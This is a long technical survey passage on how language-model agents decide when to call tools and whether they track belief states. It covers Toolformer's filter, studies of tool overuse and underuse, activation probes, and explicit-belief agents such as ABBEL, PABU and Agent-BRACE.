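The filter score is a weighted log ratio of the text's probability with the tool's reply to its probability without the reply. It resembles information gain, but it is computed only on the continuation that someone actually wrote, whereas information gain averages over all possible continuations. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a similar score as a reward for search agents in *IG-Search*, and note in a footnote that it is not information gain in Shannon's sense.

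The filter also depends on how well a reply helps predict the passage, even when the passage is wrong. If a web page gives the wrong birthplace, a correct reply makes the page harder to predict, so the filter discards the call, but a wrong reply that matches the page passes. The filter can also keep irrelevant replies. In one example from the paper, the passage began "Catch this fast train to success!" and a search returned the chart history of a 1971 single. The reply contributed nothing, but the call scored 0.92, enough to pass the lower threshold. A calendar lookup before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although the paper marks it as useful.

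Toolformer's filter leaves out two quantities that an agent would need to decide whether to call a tool. It ignores the time and money a call takes, so it applies the same kind of test to a slow paid search and an instant sum. It also keeps no record of how often a tool is right, which is given as 0.85 in the tiger problem. Schick and colleagues suggest that some noise among the surviving calls is useful because it keeps the model from always following what a tool returns. That may be true, but general caution about tool results doesn't provide an estimate of each tool's reliability.

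The score can be computed only during training, because it depends on the rest of the passage, which the model has not yet written when it decides whether to make a call. At run time, the agent instead has the probability that the model assigns to the call marker.

### Did the model learn when to call?

In most of the tests, the model could open a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, with a limit of one call per question. On LAMA, a set of short statements with a missing fact, it used the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, another tool in 0.7% and none in 1.2%. It used the calculator on 97.9% of math problems. At these rates, the model was hardly choosing when to call a tool, but the calls raised accuracy a great deal. On T-REx, one part of LAMA, it scored 53.5%, compared with 34.9% with calls disabled and 39.8% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger.

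Schick and colleagues then tried stricter decoding, in which a call starts only if the marker is the most likely token. The model called a tool on 40.3% of T-REx questions. It scored 44.3% on the questions it answered alone, compared with its 34.9% average without tools, so it was calling tools on the questions it was worse at. They describe this as being "calibrated to some extent", but it is discrimination rather than calibration, because the model outputs no probability that could be checked against a frequency. They add that the effect disappears with looser decoding.

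Subtracting the published results for each cutoff from those for the next gives a more detailed picture:

| Best rank of the call marker | Share of T-REx questions | Accuracy without a call | Accuracy with a call (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 21% | 53% |
| 2–3 | 42.5% | 50% | 63% |
| 4–10 | 15.3% | 30% | 32% |
| Below 10 | 1.9% | 22.5% | no calls |

The marker's rank was very informative only when it came first. The model knew the answers best when the marker came second or third, and its accuracy fell again at lower ranks, so rank does not work as a scale of need. Calls helped even on the questions the model knew best, so a policy of calling almost every time gave the highest total score and was the right one if the number of calls didn't matter. On WebQuestions, another test set, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of questions when the marker had to rank first, and it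 gained just 0.4 points over using no tools. Allowing a call whenever the marker was among the top three tokens raised the call rate to 99.3% and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%.

The paper lists several limitations. The model cannot feed one tool's output into another, because the training calls were generated separately for each tool. It cannot browse search results or rephrase a failed query. Whether it calls a tool often depends on the exact wording of the input. The method is also inefficient for some tools: more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. The decision to call a tool does not take into account how much computation the call requires.

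### Training models to judge the need for a call

Current models are trained differently from Toolformer but still decide when to call a tool in much the same way. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 calls a tool exactly when a call marker is its most likely first token, which is the rule Toolformer follows under strict decoding.

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions that mix easy steps with steps that need a tool, and gave a written reason for each choice of whether to use one. Tool use fell by 24% while performance improved by 37%. GPT-4o helped write the annotations, and every model trained on the same ones, so a model could learn from them that recent facts generally need a search, but not which facts it is missing itself.

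Reinforcement learning brought back the problem of free calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model while it trained on math problems with a reward for correct answers only. Its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They explain this with a condition for when a call pays:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no call}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{call}} - C_{\text{no call}})$$

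Here $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $C$ is the cost of each option and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. This is a simple case of the value of information. If the reward ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero and any improvement, however small, justifies a call. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each call reduced the model's average from 5.1 calls to 1.7 across three test sets and lowered accuracy by about one point.

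Liang and colleagues found that penalizing unhelpful searches at full strength could teach a model to stop searching, so they reduced the penalty to a tenth of that.

Deciding which searches to reward is also hard. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) examined a method in which a small model learns from a larger model's token-by-token preferences, which are fixed before the search runs. The method penalized 19.8% of queries although they found useful evidence, and rewarded 23.9% although they found misleading evidence.

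### Needless calls and missing calls

Qian and colleagues measure tool overuse as $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the share of questions a model can answer without tools and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that could answer 80% of questions alone and called a tool on half of those would have an overuse score of 40%. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse score was above 50% on grade-school math. The measure doesn't count cases where a model fails to call a tool it needs.

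Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted both. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, and said it needed a tool if it failed even once. Then they offered it a calculator or a search engine. These are the errors as a percentage of all questions:

| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missing | TruthfulQA: needless | TruthfulQA: missing |
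|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but searched too little on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, so a general instruction to use tools more often, or less often, would fix one problem and worsen the other. The standard for needing a tool is strict, since a model that is right nine times in ten still counts as needing one, and this inflates the count of missing calls.

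Larger models also have trouble judging when a tool call helps. Zeng and colleagues found that six commercial and other leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls on math problems they could usually solve alone and 0.58 on those they usually could not. With tools, Gemini 3 rose from 12% to 63% on its hard problems and fell from 98% to 86% on its easy ones. Part of both changes may be an artifact, because the researchers sorted the problems by the model's score without tools, and extreme scores tend to move toward the middle on a second measurement, but the 51-point gain is far too large for this to explain all of it.

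Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared what models chose with what would have been best. The task was to describe people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, with web search available. The scores are for factual accuracy, with the share of cases in which the model searched in parentheses:

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
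|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 searched in a third of cases and did no better than if it had never searched. The last column overstates what good decisions about when to search could achieve, because it takes the better of two runs for every entity and some of the difference between runs is luck. The harm from needless searches is clearer, since searching made GPT-OSS-120B's description worse in 32% of the cases where it already described the entity well.

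Asking models to make fewer tool calls can stop them from making calls they need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks at three levels of difficulty, from naming the capital of France to giving facts about invented places. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive, Qwen3-4B also dropped calls it needed, and each call avoided reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy with the same prompt. But when the models had to reason first about whether they needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

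In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the ordinary questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

An available tool can make a model less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models simple questions, then asked them again with a related but useless tool available. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% while calling the tool only 7.8% of the time, so a count of needless calls would miss this failure. Without a tool, it could identify an anemometer, but when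 offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast was unaffected. Adding one sentence to the prompt about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, so the model still had the knowledge.

### Do models know that they need a tool?

Several groups have tried to tell whether a model needs a tool from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a model would fail without a tool. The probe made this prediction before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models.

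To find where the decision goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In most of the errors they traced, the first probe was right but the model did the opposite, which they call a gap between knowing and doing. The two signals also pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the last layers, just before the model chose its next token.

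"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe can succeed by detecting features of the question that suggest difficulty, such as trillions in a sum. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on TruthfulQA, where the wording offers few clues. But Sun and colleagues' probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

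Whatever this signal represents, it can improve decisions about when to call a tool. When Cheng and colleagues let the probe force or block the call marker, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% of questions on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues used their probe to start the model's reply with a sentence saying whether it needed a tool, which cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) changed the activations directly and raised accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 0.29 to 0.56, at about one search per question. Extra reasoning is less dependable. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that it reduced unnecessary calls but made the model miss more necessary ones.

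A model that needs help may still not benefit from a tool call, however. Wu and colleagues trained some probes to predict need and others to predict whether a call would improve the answer. The need probes usually did better than the model's own account of whether it needed help. The benefit probes were only slightly better than letting the model decide, because the benefit also depends on the quality of the tool's reply and on whether the model uses it well. Toolformer's filter could measure that benefit only because it already had the reply and the rest of the passage. Relying on need alone can make results worse. When the need probe was used to decide on calls, Mistral's score for describing entities rose from 0.70 to 0.79, but on hard arithmetic it used the calculator on 43% of problems instead of 5%, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

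## Is the transcript already a belief state?

The natural defense of ReAct's design is that an agent with a full transcript needs no separate belief state, because the transcript already records the actions and observations the agent would compute it from.

### The argument from history

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The correct belief is a function of the history. Given the starting probabilities and the rules $T$ and $O$, each history $h$ leads to exactly one belief $b(h)$.
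2. The model reads the whole history before every action.
3. Suppose another agent chooses actions from its belief by some policy $\tilde\pi$. Then there is a policy on histories that behaves identically, namely $\pi(a \mid h) = \tilde\pi(a \mid b(h))$.
4. So a model that reads the history can act as well as any agent that tracks a belief.

This is correct if "can" means only that such a policy exists. Chattopadhayay and Halder, whose Belief-State Engine replaces the transcript with an explicit belief, agree. A belief is a compression of the history, so it adds no information. The first premise relies on $T$ and $O$, which the transcript doesn't contain, but an agent with an explicit belief needs them too.

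A particular language model may not have learned the policy in premise 3. Chattopadhayay and Halder call a policy "belief measurable" if it acts the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief. They argue that language models generally fail this condition because they read the history as text, which varies with order, formatting and accumulated reasoning. The model's design also doesn't require it to compute the belief.

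### Two transcripts with the same evidence

The tiger problem gives a simple example. Here are two runs in which the agent listens four times and writes one thought:

| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| First growl | left | right |
| Thought after the first growl | "The tiger is probably on the left." | "The tiger is probably on the right." |
| Second growl | right | left |
| Third growl | left | left |
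| Fourth growl | left | left |
| Correct belief in "left" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Correct belief in "left" without the first growl | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Both runs end with two more growls from the left than from the right, so an agent that acts on its belief opens the right-hand door in both. A language model's input differs between the runs, and in one it includes the model's own earlier statement that the tiger is probably on the right. The model might still act the same way in both runs, but this isn't guaranteed.

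The second premise also fails in long runs, when developers cut or summarize the transcript to fit the model's context window. If only the last three growls fit, the belief from transcript A drops to 0.85, too low to open a door, while the belief from transcript B rises to 0.99. Summaries cause a different problem. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing agent memories store conclusions drawn from noisy observations as if they were certain, which reduces a belief to a point estimate.

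In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an inserted sentence could change the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it found its way through a small grid. The model could see the whole map, so the correct belief was never in doubt. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it was going to make, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. The assertion contained no new evidence about the grid, so an agent acting on a correct belief would have ignored it.

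Agents can also fail to use an observation that is in the transcript. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 cases from the household game ALFWorld in which a trained agent's reasoning ignored what it had just seen. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table and keeps searching for one. To measure what the agents believed, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the transcript and compared the model's scores for the two answers, after subtracting any bias toward "yes" or "no" that the question produced without a transcript.

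Before the action, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they held a strong and incorrect belief about it. The observation then moved that belief slightly toward the truth, but not enough to make it correct. In terms of the Bayes filter, the prediction was wrong and the correction was too weak. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state, the beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often, though the description may also have supplied other useful facts. Because the researchers selected cases where the agent had ignored an observation, the experiment helps explain this failure but doesn't show how common it is.

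### Belief states inside trained networks

The best reply to these objections is that a network can compute a belief without writing it down. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such beliefs in the residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token, which every layer reads and updates.

Training on next-token prediction should push a network to keep different beliefs about a process's hidden state distinct, even when they imply the same odds for the next token. Take a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give even odds on the next bit, but the bit after that is certainly 0 after "01" and has only a 1/4 probability of being 0 after "10". A network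 that merged these two beliefs would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with small transformers. They generated the training sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Because they knew the process, they could compute the correct belief $\eta$ after every sequence. Each new token $x$ updates it by

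$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula performs prediction and correction in a single step.

They then recorded the network's activations $a$ for each sequence and fitted a linear regression, $b \approx Wa + c$, to recover the correct belief $b$. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Using the regression, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that reproduced this fractal. The regression still fit well when they trained it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, it no longer reproduced the fractal, so the shape did not come from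 the regression alone.

A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore represented more than its next-token prediction.

These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues found representations of beliefs but did not test whether the network produces them by Bayesian updating. For natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store only a compressed version.

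Later work has moved toward realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbor on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter model then trained on the text alone. A regression on its activations recovered the correct belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its top guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma itself.

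Most of that success came from recognizing the current direction in recent text. A comparison model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to knowledge of where the direction could go next, which the prediction step provides.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text, a long list of random numbers whose average suddenly switched from 300 to 700. The model's activations encoded the average and spread of the numbers. After the switch, its predictions quickly moved to the new average, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. Some temporary widening is appropriate when the evidence has just changed. The experiment covers only lists of numbers, where the researchers knew what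 to look for.

With ordinary prose, nobody knows in advance which hidden variables a model might track. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a belief over a few alternatives, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the arrangement predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also responded when Levinson pushed the activations toward a chosen alternative, and randomly assembled groups responded about as well as most of the candidates. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The candidates also involve properties of the text, such as whether it is in the first or third person, whereas an airline agent needs beliefs about things like seats and fares.

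### Beliefs, reports and moves in strategic games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether large models form such beliefs and act on them. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play three kinds of games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities with which the opponent picks each action. The other two are a three-player poker game with 20 cards and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide that.

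They measured the models' beliefs in two ways. The internal probe was a linear model that predicted the hidden fact from the language model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it named its action. The verbal probe was a direct question to the language model. The internal probe was more accurate in four of the five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, where they couldn't train a standard probe and used a cruder method.

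The comparison somewhat favors the internal probes, which learned from hundreds or thousands of labeled games and could correct for a model's consistent errors. The probes might also have done the inference themselves from a stored copy of the moves. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model directly on the moves and payoffs. It did almost as well as the internal probe on the opponent's action probabilities, which are nearly a simple tally. But it was no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent belonged to, or at finding the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone). The language model had therefore already done part of the inference for those two tasks.

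Probe accuracy fell as the inference got longer. When the prompt gave the action probabilities of both types, the probes for the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%. When the model had to derive each type's behavior from payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

#### Updating over a long game

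In one game, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds on the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether in round 2 or round 12. Sobotka and colleagues compared the logarithm of each actual factor with the logarithm of the correct one.

Early in the game, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount. Later they still moved in the right direction, but too little. The correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs followed the correct updates less closely at the start, and they also got worse. The prompts were short, so the history still fit in the models' context windows.

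GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed the same but slower decline in their stated beliefs, so the problem is not just an artifact of the probes or of older open models. An agent that under-reacts this way after ten rounds may read every new result and still keep an outdated conclusion.

#### From belief to action

The models made poor use of their beliefs. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best play with full knowledge of the opponent's probabilities scores 100, Llama scored about 34. Choosing the best reply to the belief decoded from its activations would have scored about 97.

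Sobotka and colleagues report that this change would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games for all three models. But they compared a definite choice with the model's action probabilities, so a model that chose the best action 99% of the time would still have counted as improvable. The 63-point difference is better evidence, but it concerns the opponent's action probabilities, which a simple tally nearly recovers. It therefore mainly shows that Llama failed to act on readily available evidence, rather than that it made a sophisticated inference and failed to use it.

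Part of the problem was that the model preferred the letter A. When A was the best reply, the model often gave it more than 90% probability. When B was the best reply, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The model still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Changing the labels hardly affected the accuracy of the decoded beliefs. The wording changed the action even though the evidence was equally good, which is a measured case of the failure that Chattopadhayay and Halder describe.

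The decoded beliefs had some effect on play. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different belief about the opponent, the models' play moved toward the action that fit that belief in about 70% of the two-action games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play substantially but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

One result supports the argument from history. Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time in the condition where its belief about the opponent's type was hardest to decode. The prompt in this version of the experiment always included the payoffs, and Llama may have chosen a good action directly from those and the past moves, without working out the type. Newer models also do better in simple games. Following its own stated belief would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games,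 but in 28.1% of three-action games.

### What reasoning changes

The open models in these games had to answer immediately with a single letter or a short move, whereas agents usually reason first. Okcu and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's decisions in the grid before and after reasoning. They decoded the model's belief about its position, used its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position, and calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move under that belief. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning cut the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268.

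After reasoning, the model's moves fit its decoded belief better, but the decoded position was less accurate. On states the probe had not seen in training, it identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. This may be because the model has chosen a move by the end of its reasoning and no longer needs to track its position.

The first of these results is weaker than it appears. Before the model reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of its moves on new states, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, so the initial loss was measured against a poor estimate of what the model was trying to achieve. The map was also fully visible, so the experiment cannot show how reasoning affects beliefs about hidden facts.

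The evidence that the written reasoning controls the move is stronger. When Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave 60–67% probability to the move that matched the reasoning and only 13–17% to the move that matched the map. In ordinary runs, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens before a decision appeared in the text, although much of the later text still reads like deliberation.

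### Tree search as a middle case

Some agents look ahead before they act. In Reasoning via Planning (2023), a language model predicts the state that would follow each possible action. A search then builds a tree from these predictions, estimates the value of its branches and explores the most promising ones further. Language Agent Tree Search (2023) applies a similar search to ReAct-style agents and also uses feedback from the environment.

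Both methods represent possible futures and how good they are, which a plain transcript does not, but neither maintains a probability distribution over what is true now. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe Reasoning via Planning as having a belief that is implicit in the tree. If the model simulated opening the same door many times and found a tiger in 15% of the simulations, that frequency would work as a belief about what is behind the door. But no step in the method makes such frequencies match the evidence so far.

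Suppose the agent has heard one growl from the left and starts its search from the state "the tiger is on the left." Every simulation of opening the right-hand door then earns 10 points. POMCP, an older search method designed for POMDPs, instead starts each simulation from a state drawn from the belief. The tiger is behind the right-hand door in 15% of its simulations, so the average score is the correct −6.5.

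More simulations from the single state would not correct the error. They would also make listening look pointless, because the tiger's position is already fixed in that tree, so listening again loses a point and can never change the decision.

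## Agents that write down an explicit belief

A belief that exists only in a model's activations is hard to inspect, and the model may not act on it. Several systems therefore have the agent write its belief down, or compute it in a separate program, and choose actions based on that record instead of the transcript. The records differ in how precisely they can express uncertainty. A prose summary mostly states what the agent takes to be true, a list of claims can include a word for how certain each one is, and a probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible state.

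### Summaries that replace the transcript

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer sets of questions by searching Wikipedia while keeping only a short record of its work. At each turn the model writes an "internal state", which mixes reasoning with notes on what it has found, and then a search query. When the result arrives, the model writes a new internal state from the old one and the result, and the system deletes the earlier turn. The prompt therefore stays about the same length as the task goes on.

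The reward depends only on correct answers, not on the quality of the notes, but a model that discards its early findings will get the early questions wrong. After training on pairs of questions, the model could handle sets of 16. On those it scored 3.5 times as high as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model twice its size, and used 3.7 times less memory. The larger model had no special training for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes.

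Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, separated the belief from the reasoning by calling the model twice per step. The first call rewrites the belief and the second chooses an action from it:

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t)$$

The first call takes the same inputs as a Bayes filter, but the belief is free text, and the update doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule.

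Three leading models of 2025, with no training for it, attempted five tasks using a written summary of their beliefs instead of the full transcript. The tasks included Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Compared with the same model reading its full transcript, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models left out facts, drew wrong conclusions (for example, that a secret code couldn't repeat a digit) and sometimes recorded events that never happened. A model with the transcript can work out its belief again, but a model with only the summary keeps the error until an observation contradicts it, and by then it may have too few turns left.

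Rewarding the beliefs directly during training reduced these errors. In a game called Combination Lock, the agent guesses a three-character code and learns after each guess which characters are right or misplaced. A program can work out from the history which characters remain possible at each position, and Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a belief only if it listed exactly those. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 when they rewarded only the outcome and 9.7 for a model trained with its full transcript.

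Most tasks have no program that can compute the right belief. For a task in which the agent questions a user and then writes code, they instead graded each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it. Grading beliefs this way raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, still below the 51.9% for a model with the full transcript. Such a grade rewards a belief for keeping information, even if its conclusion is wrong.

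On MEM1's own task, a version of ABBEL with a penalty for long beliefs scored 40% higher than MEM1 on sets of 16 questions and used a third less memory. It did about as well as a model trained with the full transcript, which needed 13 times as much memory. The second comparison shows a large memory saving but no evidence that the summary improved the answers.

### PABU: keeping track of progress

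Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, gave the summary a fixed structure. The name stands for Progress-Aware Belief Update, and the belief has five parts:

- the user's request
- the current stage of the task, such as "find the milk"
- the actions already tried during this stage
- the actions now available
- the observations the agent has chosen to save

At each step, the model uses a single call to choose whether to save the latest observation, state the current stage and pick the next action. An action that doesn't complete the stage goes on the list of attempts. For an agent looking for a knife, the list could show that it had walked up to a cabinet but never opened it.

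The training data for these updates came from successful runs. The researchers identified the critical actions in each run, meaning those it would have failed without. A language model then described the progress each critical action made and marked which observations the agent would need later. The new model learned from these labels what to save, which stage it was in and what to do next. Where the original agent had taken a detour, the new model was trained to take the next critical action instead.

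Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier model trained on the same runs. The 23.9% improvement that Jiang and colleagues report is relative. PABU needed 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for the earlier model with the lowest published step count.

Most of this gain seems to come from better training targets. In ALFWorld, a model that read the full history succeeded 48.5% of the time when it learned from every original action, 80.5% when it learned only from actions that made progress, and 84.5% when critical actions replaced the detours. Switching from the full history to PABU's belief then raised success to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read. PABU did worse than ATLAS in the two environments closest to ordinary tool use, looking up weather (35% against 60%) and films (75% against 90%), though each appears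 to have only about 20 test tasks.

Jiang and colleagues state that their belief is "not a probabilistic estimate over latent environment states". *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that summaries are point estimates, because the model picks the most likely state and writes it down as fact. This is slightly too strong, because the beliefs in Combination Lock list every character that is still possible, although they don't indicate which are more likely.

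### Claims with certainty words

Agent-BRACE splits the agent into two language models. The belief model reads the goal, its previous belief and the new observation, and writes a list of short claims about the agent's location, the exits, the relevant objects, the inventory and progress toward the goal. The policy model reads the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the transcript, and chooses an action.

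Every claim carries one of seven labels, which the prompt defines by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Observed this turn |
| Almost certain | Observed earlier and not contradicted since |
| Probable | Inferred from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | Not visited yet, but there is some reason to believe it |
| Unlikely | Nearby rooms visited, nothing found to support it |
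| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| Unknown | No evidence |

The step down from "confirmed" to "almost certain" works as a crude version of a Bayes filter's prediction step, because it allows for changes in the world since the agent last looked. A Bayes filter would also need the agent's last action, which the belief model doesn't receive, but this probably matters little because text games usually describe what an action did. A bigger difference is that the claims aren't linked to each other. If a key is in one of three rooms, the probabilities should add up to 1, and finding the key in one room should rule out the others, but the belief model has to make those changes itself, claim by claim.

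#### How the belief model learns

The belief model first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. Reinforcement learning then trains both models together. The policy model earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, while the belief model has a reward with five parts:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{tracking}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{success}}\right)$$

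- **Format** is zero if the belief breaks the required structure, which cancels everything else.
- **Tracking** is the share of new facts that the belief picked up, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date. A belief that records three of four new facts and has one stale claim in ten earns 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
- **Correctness** compares each claim with the true state of the game. A claim earns half credit if the fact is right but the label is wrong.
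- **Diversity** is highest when the claims are spread evenly over the seven labels.
- **Success** is a discounted reward if the agent completes the task.

A third language model judges tracking and correctness. It needs the true state to judge correctness, which a game engine can supply but an airline usually can't, since nobody has a record of what each customer really wants. The method doesn't depend entirely on these judgments. When Singh and colleagues set both judged rewards to zero, the larger agent's average success rate fell only from 79.3% to 75.3%.

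The diversity reward can work against accuracy. An agent that has just seen everything relevant should label every claim "confirmed", but its diversity score would then be zero.

#### Results on text games

Singh and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, on a text game called Quest, where the agent explores rooms and collects objects. They tested them on harder versions of Quest and on two unfamiliar games, Treasure and Cooking. These are the success rates in percent:

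| Method | 3B, average | 4B, average | 4B, Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| MEM1 | 37.3 | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| ReAct, trained by reinforcement learning | 45.3 | 54.2 | 13.0 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
| Actions only, trained by reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 | 69.0 |

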